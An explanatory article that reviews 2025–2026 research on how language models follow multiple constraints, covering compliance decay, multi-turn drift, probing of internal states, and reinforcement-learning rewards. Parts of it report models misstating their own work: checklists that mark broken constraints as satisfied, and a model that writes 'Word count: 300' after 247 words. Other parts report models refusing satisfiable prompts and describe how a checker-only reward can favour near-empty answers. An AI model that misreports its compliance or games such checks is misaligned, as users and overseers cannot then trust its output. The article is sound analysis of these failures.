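The estimated success rate for a prompt with one constraint is 72.0%, and each additional constraint multiplies that rate by 0.922. For eight constraints, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints. Its predictions for prompts with nine to twelve were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

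The all-constraints rate fell much faster. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, dropped below 50% at seven constraints and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. Twelve of the 15 models were below 50% at three or fewer. But GPT-5.5 included thousands of words in Arize's test, so the number of constraints alone is a poor guide to whether a model can satisfy them.

Some of the low scores reflect the test set-up. Most models had 4,096 tokens for their whole output, and reasoning could use up much of that. With a limit of 16,384, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also given a larger limit, fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Many of the constraints, such as writing sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, are also stranger than anything a host would ask for.

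Vasileva also measured whether constraints tend to fail together. Over 601 pairs, the average correlation between pass/fail results was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that both constraints always pass or fail together. The few strong correlations came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a rule about the sentence count and a rule that the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that choosing compatible constraints won't prevent the collapse.

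### Why the averages do not multiply

Even if failures are nearly independent, the average per-constraint rate is a poor predictor of the all-constraints rate. At eight constraints, the average was 40.7%, which would predict that less than 0.1% of responses satisfy all eight (0.407⁸). The actual rate was 5.7%, about 75 times the prediction.

The average covers very unequal models, which explains much of the difference. If one model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time and another never satisfies any, their average is 40%, which would imply that they satisfy all eight constraints in 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, of responses. But the first model satisfies all eight in 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its responses, so the two together succeed in more than 8%.

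The real models were nearly as far apart. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 had a per-constraint rate of 80.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Accounting for differences between models therefore raises the prediction about twentyfold, but it is still well short of 5.7%.

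A gap also remains within a single model. GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate at six constraints was 85.8%, which predicts that it would meet all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. Differences between constraints can explain some of this gap, but only if they make some prompts easier than others. For example, if one prompt has two constraints that a model always meets and another has two that it meets half the time, the average rate is 75%, which predicts that the model will meet both constraints in 56% of responses (0.75²). It actually meets both in 100% of responses to the first prompt and 25% to the second, or 62.5% overall. If each prompt instead had one easy and one hard constraint, the overall rate would be 50%, which is below the prediction.

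Failures that affect a whole response also matter. If a model refuses 59 requests out of 100 and answers the other 41 perfectly, its per-constraint and all-constraints rates are both 41%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the tags marking its final answer, so the program checked its reasoning as well. When it included the tags, its answer tended to satisfy every constraint.

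Even the weak correlation that Vasileva measured makes a large difference when a request has eight constraints. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of linked outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of constraints raises the chance of satisfying all eight from under 0.1% to about 0.5%. Vasileva's figure for each pair is also the median across the models tested, which can hide a few models whose failures are strongly linked.

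These effects overlap, so their sizes can't be added, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes. Assuming that a model breaks each rule independently of the others still helps explain why a model that follows each rule fairly reliably often breaks at least one in a list. But a developer who needs to know how often a model meets every constraint should measure it with that model and those rules, because multiplying published averages can give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

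### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's test, with each added constraint, models' success rate fell about twice as much, relative to its original level, for constraints on a text's structure as for constraints on particular words or letters. Models always produced the right paragraph structure when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across all prompts. Their success rate at avoiding a single banned word fell only from 98% to 90%.

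Vasileva attributes the difference to whether the model has to keep track of a constraint throughout the writing. The constraints for which compliance fell fastest tended to have many near misses, such as a text of 48 words when the prompt asked for 50. A near miss suggests that the model took account of the constraint but didn't meet it exactly. Avoiding a forbidden letter is an exception. It requires attention at every word, and models managed it only about half the time, but they did no worse when other constraints were added.

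Vasileva also tested which constraints models drop when a prompt is impossible to satisfy in full. When a prompt banned a letter but required words that contained it, models included the words at least 73% of the time and obeyed the ban at most 7% of the time. When a prompt had many constraints that could not all be met, models mostly met the easy ones, such as avoiding a single word, and missed exact word counts.

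That order reflects how hard each constraint is to follow, not how much it matters to the user. The nut allergy resembles a banned word, which is encouraging, but it rules out many words and some dishes whose names don't mention nuts. None of these tests treats one constraint as defining, so they don't show whether models keep following that constraint as the list grows. Researchers could find out by adding minor rules to the menu request one at a time and checking each menu for nuts.

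### Following a rule while doing a task

A model can also fail to follow a rule when it has more work to do. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second task to 90 prompts from IFEval, most of them small writing tasks with one formatting rule. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five school maths problems or a news article to summarise. Without it, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule in 86% to 89% of responses. Adding it lowered compliance in every condition, by 1 to 20 percentage points, and five maths problems lowered it the most.

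Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response. When Mittal added a single maths problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, although there were only six prompts of each type. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal suggests that models keep following a ban because every new word is an occasion to apply it. Mittal's and Vasileva's results mostly agree, although this explanation seems to contradict Vasileva's claim that models fail at sustained tracking. A ban on a word applies in the same way throughout the response, while a word count or a closing phrase depends on how much the model has written and how much is still to come.

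Some of these failures may be disagreements about what the rule covers. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, then asked for a summary of an article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary after it, which counted as a failure, but a user might well have meant the rule to apply only to the song. In about two thirds of the 187 failures that Mittal classified, the model followed the rule in one part of the response and broke it in another.

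*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) made the scope of each constraint explicit. In October 2026, the researchers had 17 models draft documents from an outline, with separate constraints for individual sections, such as writing one in German. On a scale where 1 means a draft satisfied every constraint, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88. When the constraints applied to the whole document and there was no outline, the same two models scored 0.71 and 0.65, although these prompts had far fewer constraints. No model scored above 0.85 on either of the two sets of whole-document prompts.

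Strong models also handled a section almost as well when other sections had more constraints. GPT-5.5's score fell by about 1.5% with each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere, compared with 5.5% for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. But the two kinds of prompt differ in more than scope, and GPT-5 nano scored higher on whole documents (0.71) than on separate sections (0.59). Splitting up the rules may therefore help only models that can already handle a long prompt. The host could try splitting them up by writing "no nuts" under each course.

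The rule can also interfere with the task. o4-mini's accuracy on a single maths problem fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when it had to follow a formatting rule, and Llama's fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. Mittal highlights a much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. Accuracy on trivia questions barely changed. The share of programs that worked also stayed fairly stable in Harada and colleagues' coding test as style rules accumulated.

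### Reminders, plans and second attempts

Mittal also tried a more prominent version of the prompt, which put the rule first, under a heading in capitals, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do, and its responses to a single maths problem were about half as long. The lighter task may explain some of the improvement.

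A second experiment used up to five rules and changed only the closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that met every constraint by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Results for individual conditions ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of at least 20, but each condition had only ten prompts. This evidence suggests that a general reminder does little to help models follow a list of rules.

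Restating the rules themselves may work better. Kutomanov describes an earlier test, MMMT-IF, in which rules accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. Part of that improvement probably came from the model no longer having to find the rules, so the gain may not carry over to a prompt that already lists them together.

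Vasileva tested three other remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference, and with a plan GPT-5.5 fell below 50% one constraint earlier. Asking a model to check and revise its response raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not help Claude Opus 4.7. At best, checking and retrying let a model handle one or two more constraints before it fell below 50%.

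For the retries, each model wrote five responses, and a prompt counted as a success if any of them satisfied every constraint. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five should succeed 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, while independent attempts would have produced gains of 51 to 54 points. The five responses were almost always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Retrying also helps only if something can pick out the successful response, which for the nut allergy means reading all five menus.

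## Why models leave out constraints they can restate

Reminders and plans help a model find a constraint, but a model can repeat a constraint word for word and still give an answer that breaks it. Similarly, some models identified that sand would run out of an open funnel but scheduled the trips anyway. Researchers have studied this gap by asking models to restate the rules they were breaking, examining the models' internal values, and switching their reasoning on and off.

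### Restating a brief and breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. The objective of one brief is to find out whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. Its constraints include using at least 20 counties with confirmed cases and excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Seven models wrote proposals for the briefs in 2,116 runs.

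In the main condition, each model wrote a proposal and then revised it over several turns. The user asked for something more novel and publishable, then for a clearer mechanism, an extra component and a tighter causal story, and finally for a finished version. Each model had standing instructions to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint. For comparison, the models wrote proposals in a single attempt, or over several turns in which the user said only "Continue." between the first and last.

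After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in that copy to restate the brief exactly. Because the brief was still in the context, this tests whether the model can find and reproduce the constraints when its proposal departs from them, not whether it remembers them. In the main condition, every model could do so in every run, after Kruthof repeated some tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro that an output limit had cut short.

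An LLM judge then scored the final proposal from 0 to 4. A proposal got 4 if it fully respected every hard constraint, 3 if it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 2 or less if it clearly violated any. The table shows how often the revised proposals scored below 4 even though the model had restated the brief correctly. It also shows the average share of constraints that a separate check by Claude Opus 4.6 marked as stretched or violated.

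| Model | Below 4, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Below 4, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

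The rates are high because the standard is strict, and a single stretched constraint puts a proposal below 4. With Opus as judge, 91% of the proposals that scored below 4 got a 3, which means they had no clear violation. But both judges may have missed some clear violations. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single attempt and in 15 of 41 revised ones. The rate for revised proposals is well below the highest rates in the table, but it is still more than a third.

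In one run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the population limit at 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that figure to the end. When asked after the fifth turn, it correctly restated the limit as 10,000, but its closing checklist then listed 1,000 and marked the limit as satisfied. This run shows a model breaking a rule it can restate, but it doesn't show an effect of refinement, because the model made the error before the user asked for any revision.

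The models' own checklists did not help find such errors. A judge marked 282 constraints as stretched or violated in the five commercial models' responses. The checklists mentioned at least 72% of these constraints but flagged none as broken. Because the constraint usually appeared in the response, the deletion test would not have caught the error.

### What repeated refinement changed

Both judges scored revised proposals lower than single attempts, although Opus gave higher scores overall than GPT-5.4. The average fell from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. The requests for improvement, rather than the number of turns, seem to have caused most of the drop. In the scores that cover every condition, 33% of single-attempt proposals scored below 4, compared with 31% when the user only said "Continue." and 53% after requests for improvement.

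Much of the problem appeared early in the conversation. When Opus scored each turn separately, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals scoring below 4 rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, when the user asked for something more novel and publishable, and reached 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. Even when GPT-5.4 was the judge, its own proposals averaged 3.58 with or without revision, so revision doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 42% in the table.

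Revised proposals also had about 15 methodological elements, compared with 10 in a single attempt. This may be why models stretched or broke resource limits most often. After revision, they did so in 26% of checks, compared with 4% for prohibitions, although only seven constraints were resource limits.

Restating the brief did not solve the problem, which suggests that the models had not simply lost sight of it. When Kruthof restated it after the second and fourth turns, the share of proposals scoring below 4 fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed for Llama (93% to 92%) or Flash-Lite (76% to 72%). In another test, a second model named the broken constraints before the next turn, and only Flash-Lite, of the four models tested, clearly improved, from 76% to 50%.

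Models may leave out constraints because they give the latest request priority over the brief. Kruthof leaves this possibility open, but it can't fully explain the omissions, because GPT-5.4 received the same requests and kept to the brief much better than Llama did.

### Prohibitions in long agent sessions

DriftBench conversations last only six turns. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested sessions of up to 25 turns in April 2026. Gamage's "omission constraints" are rules against doing something, such as using bullet points, so breaking one is an error of commission. "Commission constraints" require something, such as an incident number, so breaking one is an error of omission. The title therefore does not mean that required content goes missing as a session grows.

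The models acted as agents investigating a fault in a simulated web application. On the second turn, they read a file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. The test included twelve models, but results for individual rules cover only four of those models. The table shows compliance after 5, 16 and 25 turns in the simplest version of the test. Each figure is based on 30 sessions.

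| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Include the incident number | End with a set tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 33% → 20% | 100% → 77% → 53% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 27% → 10% | 100% → 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 47% → 40% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 60% → 63% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 37% → 97% → 100% | 43% → 80% → 87% |
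| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The decline was mostly in following the rule against bullet points, with a smaller decline for Mistral on the rule against code blocks. Models followed the other three prohibitions, on headers, the first person and the word "however", in at least 87% of sessions at every length. Qwen often left out a required ending. These results don't support the general claim that prohibitions fade and requirements last, and in DriftBench, models broke prohibitions less than any other type of constraint. It is more likely that the bullet-point rule failed because models have a strong habit of using bullet points in technical reports. In *Harness-IF*, too, models were worse at following rules that went against their defaults.

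Gamage attributes the decline to attention, arguing that the rules carry less weight as more text accumulates. But models may also copy their earlier responses, repeating a report number that appears in ten messages or a bullet list that slipped into one. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Rewriting the earlier messages to obey every rule, then asking for the report, would show how much of the decline comes from copying.

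Only the results for the required items bear on missing content, and Mistral never left out the incident number. The experiment didn't ask the models to restate the rules, so it can't show whether they could have repeated the ones they broke. It does show that a response can contain a required item and still break another rule. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have passed all of Mistral's reports.

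### Three ways to lose a search condition

DriftBench and the agent sessions show only what models write. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (September 2026) looked inside eight open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The models acted as booking assistants and had to turn each conversation into a database search made up of named fields, called slots, such as the area or the price range. A lost constraint therefore shows up as a missing slot.

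The researchers trained a readout, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values. They applied it at the last position before the model writes its search. For each slot, the readout estimates the probability that the user has set a condition there. They treated a slot as active if the probability was at least 0.7 and inactive if it was at most 0.3.

The readout covers which slots are active but not what values they should have. At that position, a similar classifier could identify a value mentioned three turns earlier only 18% to 31% of the time, compared with 96% to 99% at the user's own words. But when the researchers added the slot's name, the figure at the name rose to between 62% and 94%. They therefore tested values by supplying the name and comparing the probabilities that the model gave to possible continuations:

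z = log P(correct value) − log P(strongest competing value)

Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the north of town, then says, "Actually, make it the centre." The model searches for cheap restaurants but leaves out the area, and the assistant warmly recommends one in the south. The same omission could have arisen in three ways:

- In a structure failure, the readout for "area" is low, say 0.2. As far as the readout can tell, the model is not treating the area as a condition at all.
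- In a binding failure, the readout is 0.9, but after "area:" the model gives "north" a probability of 60% and "centre" 20%. Then z = log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. The condition is active with the outdated value.
- In a deployment failure, the readout is 0.9 and the probabilities are reversed, so z is about 1.1. The condition is active and the model prefers the right value, but the area never reaches the search.

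If the readout were 0.5, Dokme and Heck would call the case ambiguous.

They then added only the missing slot's name to the search the model had written and let the model fill in the value. In the example, adding "area:" should repair the deployment failure, but with the binding failure the model would probably fill in "north". The table shows how often adding the name worked for two of the models.

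| Kind of omission | Qwen2.5 7B: cases | Repaired | Llama 3.1 8B: cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 48% | 152 | 13% |
| Binding | 38 | 13% | 28 | 4% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93% | 72 | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55% | 113 | 13% |

Deployment failures were the easiest to repair in both models, but their share of all omissions ranged from 11% in Mistral 7B to 55% in OLMo 2 7B. Nearly a third of the omissions in the table were ambiguous. The binding group also includes failures that don't involve outdated values. When the researchers later searched the users' messages for the missing values in 198 binding failures from seven models, they found no usable value in 112. Some of those users may have accepted a suggestion from the assistant without repeating it.

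The experiment suggests a way to understand DriftBench. Asking a model to restate a brief gives it a cue, much as adding "area:" does. A model may be able to state the population limit when asked, even though nothing prompted it to apply the limit while writing the proposal.

In another experiment, Dokme and Heck studied wrong values instead of missing ones. They collected cases where a user had changed a condition and the model still searched for the old value. They blocked the model's attention to the outdated words, such as "north", and had it write the search again. This repaired 17 of 28 errors (61%) in Qwen and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama. Blocking random or unrelated text repaired 7% to 11%.

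When the search was already right, blocking the outdated words made it wrong in about 1% of cases or fewer, while blocking the current words made it wrong in 84% to 90%. Outdated text therefore causes some of these errors. But the method requires knowing in advance which words are outdated, and most of Llama's errors remained.

### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

A model that reasons before answering can restate the constraint and plan its answer around it. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran the 541 IFEval prompts on five Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of responses that met all their constraints by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

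This average change is small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts succeeded only with reasoning and 5.4% only without it, so the outcome changed for about one prompt in ten while the overall score fell by only 0.6 points. Across the five models, the outcome changed for 10% to 20% of prompts.

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups.

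| Group | Examples | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total number of words, how often a letter appears, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 points |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all capitals, an exact closing phrase, a required language | −8.5 points |
| Neutral (11 types) | Forbidden words, required keywords, JSON format | +0.6 points |

Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results and labeled the types that consistently got worse "precision", so the contrast in the table is partly built in. Other models provide a better test, and the contrast also appears in four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent. Reasoning raised their planning scores by 11 to 20 points and lowered their precision scores by 5 to 10. Unlike the Qwen3 models, none of the four got worse overall.

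Length explains much of the loss in precision. Reasoning made the final answers longer on average, and each extra sentence gives the model another chance to add a comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Those pairs leave out the prompts where reasoning changed the length most, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of length's effect.

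The nut allergy constraint is most like a list of forbidden words, for which reasoning made no consistent difference. IFEval also states every constraint openly, so we can infer little from these results about hidden ones.

Even where reasoning helps on average, a model can plan to meet a constraint and still miss it. The smallest Qwen3 model, asked for two poems totalling at least 300 words, planned 150 words for each but wrote 247 in total and added "Word count: 300" at the end. Another Qwen3 model had to write a staff assessment in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. It checked its headings at length and reported five, but the finished text contained 69. Senthil Kumar describes both failures as gaps between plan and execution. That fits the poems, but the assessment went wrong in the planning, because the model's final count covered only the headings.

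### How far the internal evidence goes

A readout shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. The slot-name experiment doesn't settle whether the model uses it in deployment failures. These are defined as cases where the model does not clearly prefer a wrong value once it has the slot's name, and the experiment then supplies that name. Structure failures don't have to pass the same test, so the definitions alone create part of the difference in repair rates. Dokme and Heck acknowledge that both steps depend on the slot's name and present the result as a prediction, not proof of separate mechanisms. A fairer comparison would include only structure failures in which the model also preferred the right value.

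A negative readout is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. One readout, trained to identify which of two values was current, was right only 51% to 59% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in both versions of 72% of paired dialogues, so it had information that the readout missed. In some structure failures, the condition may likewise have been active in a form the readout couldn't detect.

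The evidence about values is stronger because the researchers intervened inside the models. Blocking attention to the user's original words lowered the rate of correct values from 47–61% to 20–24%, depending on the model. The effect was even clearer when they replaced the internal values at those words with ones from a dialogue that named a different value. The models then gave the substituted value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%. These results support the causal claim that the user's words determine the value in the search. To show that the readout's signal determines which slots appear, researchers would have to raise or lower that signal inside the model and see whether "area" enters or leaves the search.

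Senthil Kumar also applied activation patching to constraints that a model met in only one of the two modes. This intervention copies internal values from the successful run into the failed one. The values came from the processing of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At least one such copy restored the constraint in 52% of the precision failures but only 31% of the planning failures. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that planning depends more on the written reasoning.

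The experiment's setup casts doubt on that interpretation. To switch reasoning off, Qwen3's software adds an empty reasoning block after the user's request. Everything before the block is identical in both modes, and causal masking prevents later text from affecting what comes before it. The copied values should therefore be the same as those they replace, apart from rounding. The results were also almost the same whichever of the two main types of component the values came from, as expected if copying them changed very little.

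Rounding differences can still alter a long response, because one changed word affects every word after it. The failed precision runs included written reasoning and the failed planning runs did not, so the precision runs had more text in which this could happen. Adding random changes of the same size to the failed runs would show how many succeed without any new information.

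## How models follow a minor rule and lose the task

A model can follow a small rule exactly and still leave out most of what the user asked for. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B explained how vaccines work in 402 words and seven numbered steps. When the request also banned the word "the", the model wrote a single 55-word paragraph. It contained no "the", so a program checking that rule would pass it.

### What a banned comma costs

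The vaccine example comes from experiments on seven models by Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (*One Token Away from Collapse*, April 2026). They took 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, and added one of eight bans to each, such as no commas, no colons, no lists or no "the". GPT-4o then compared the responses with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and scored both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

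| Model | Average loss of comprehensiveness | Pairs in which GPT-4o preferred the response without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper reports losses of 14% to 48%, but the 14% is Mistral's loss according to a different judge, GPT-4o mini. With only commas banned, Qwen2.5's loss was 71%. Ten people with scientific training compared 960 pairs of responses from Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 without knowing which were written under a ban. They found losses of 17%, 27% and 47%, close to GPT-4o's figures.

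To check whether the shorter responses were simply more concise, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of the unrestricted responses and look for each one in the restricted version. On average, it found 49.8% of them. This probably overstates the loss, because two full answers to the same question rarely make all the same points, and the researchers didn't measure how many claims two unrestricted responses would share. Mistral's responses under the list ban provide a rough baseline. They were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones and GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive, but they contained just 59% of the claims. Compared with that baseline, the averages for Llama (57%) and Mistral (54%) show little loss of facts, while Qwen2.5's 38% shows a large one.

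Companies often set rules about tone, which are more common than bans on commas. A rule to stay formal made Llama 3.1's responses 13% less comprehensive and Qwen2.5's 20% less. A rule against openers such as "Certainly!" reduced comprehensiveness by 18% and 40%, respectively. Under that rule, Qwen2.5's average response shrank from 448 words to 113, although the rule restricted only the first few words.

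### Whether the models plan too little

A model told not to use commas might write less because it can't explain the topic without them, or because it plans a short answer before it starts writing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue for the second explanation and call this a planning failure.

The models kept more of their unrestricted length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the response to obey the ban. Llama 3.1 kept 96% this way, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. Mistral kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen2.5 kept 59% instead of 13%. In the vaccine example, the rewrite included all seven steps in 323 words without using "the". The models can therefore write long answers that obey these bans, although Qwen2.5 kept only 40% of the length when it had to remove commas.

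However, the rewriting prompt, unlike the original, also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain some of the recovery. Adding that instruction to the original prompt would show how much. If the full answer came back, the models may have taken the ban as a hint to be brief.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the plan inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple formula like the readouts in the search experiments, to predict a response's length from the internal values at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe with R², the share of the variation in length that its predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. The best R² ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3, and it tended to be higher in models that lost more comprehensiveness.

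This fits the idea of an early plan, but it would also happen if the probe only detected the ban. Suppose a model always writes 400 words without a ban and 50 with one. A probe that detected only the ban would predict every length correctly. If the ban barely affected length, the same probe would explain almost none of the variation in length. R² should therefore rise with the size of the loss whether or not the model has a plan. A better test would be to predict differences in length among requests with the same ban.

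The third piece of evidence comes from base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. Under the same bans, comprehensiveness fell by 8% in base Llama 3.1 and 11% in base Mistral, but rose by 7% in base Qwen2.5. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches models a few templates for a full answer, with headings and numbered steps, and that models give a minimal answer when a ban blocks those templates.

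That may be right, but base models are an imperfect control. They often don't do what a prompt asks, and a ban can't make a response worse if the model ignores it. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 obeyed the bans in about 95% of responses after tuning, but gives no such figure for the base models. The base models' unrestricted responses also scored only about 6 out of 10, so they had less room to get worse. Probes on two base models had a negative R², but the researchers trained those probes on 30 examples instead of 120. The rewriting experiment is the best of this evidence. It shows that the ability is present, but not at what point it becomes settled that the model won't use it.

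### Why single scores miss the loss

The measured loss depends heavily on whether the judge compares the responses. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama 3.1's responses one at a time, the bans appeared to lower quality by 3.5%, but when it saw each pair side by side, the loss was 23.4%. For the list ban, the figures were 0% and 12.9%. A 55-word paragraph on vaccines can be accurate and clear, so a judge that hasn't seen the longer version has little reason to mark it down.

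The single score also averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while in the side-by-side comparison the judge assessed comprehensiveness and had instructions to use the full scale. Those differences could account for part of the gap. Like the judge scoring one response, users don't normally see the answer they would have received without the rule.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

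None of the seven models is newer than 2025. Tests of stronger models found smaller losses, mostly on difficult problems. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with maths, question-answering and coding tasks that a model had already solved. They turned features of its successful response, such as its length or certain words, into rules and asked it to solve the task again. The original response met these rules, so the rules couldn't have made the task impossible.

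Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these tasks the second time, the best result of 21 models. In a separate maths test, eight models included the required keywords more than 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. Not all of this loss comes from the rules. When Qi and colleagues made the wording of the maths problems longer without adding rules, six smaller models failed 2% to 7% of the problems they had solved before. With the rules, they failed 9% to 14%.

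Requiring answers in a format such as JSON has a similar effect on some models. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that, on hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without JSON, while GPT-4o mini fell from 62% to 34% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 53%. But *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found no loss for Haiku 4.5 on maths, and almost none for two other recent closed models when a prompt alone requested the format. The results probably differ because Fan's template asked for so much detail that many of Haiku's responses ran out of space.

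Both studies recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. Even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems in Fan's test, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

### How training rewards an empty answer

Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program takes the place of the reward model. One round of training for rule-following works like this:

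1. The developers take a request and add one or more rules that a program can check.
2. The model writes several responses, often 8 or 16.
3. The program checks each response and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each response an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

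Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the host asks for a nut-free dinner menu and adds "Use no commas." The model writes eight responses. The table uses invented data to compare a reward that depends only on commas with one that also requires the response to contain a menu.

| Kind of response | Number written | Number without commas | Average advantage, commas only | Average advantage, commas and menu |
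|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu with descriptions | 4 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Names of three dishes | 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 |
| The title "Dinner menu" | 2 | 2 | +1.00 | −0.58 |

With the comma check alone, half the responses pass. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a pass has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. The one full menu without commas gets the same advantage as the bare title. But the other three full menus fail, while the title passes every time, so the title gains most overall. The model will write it more often in later rounds, and it could become the usual answer. A second program that searched for nuts would also pass the title, because it contains no food.

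If the reward also requires a menu, the title alone fails. The three dish names then score highest because a shorter text has fewer places for a comma, so the new reward still favours answers with little content.

### IFBench and a second reward

This kind of training works very well on the rules it covers. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (July 2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested whether it also helps with rules a model has never practised. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts, made by adding 58 new types of constraint to requests from real users. One type requires two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. For training, they used the constraint types in IFEval and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench.

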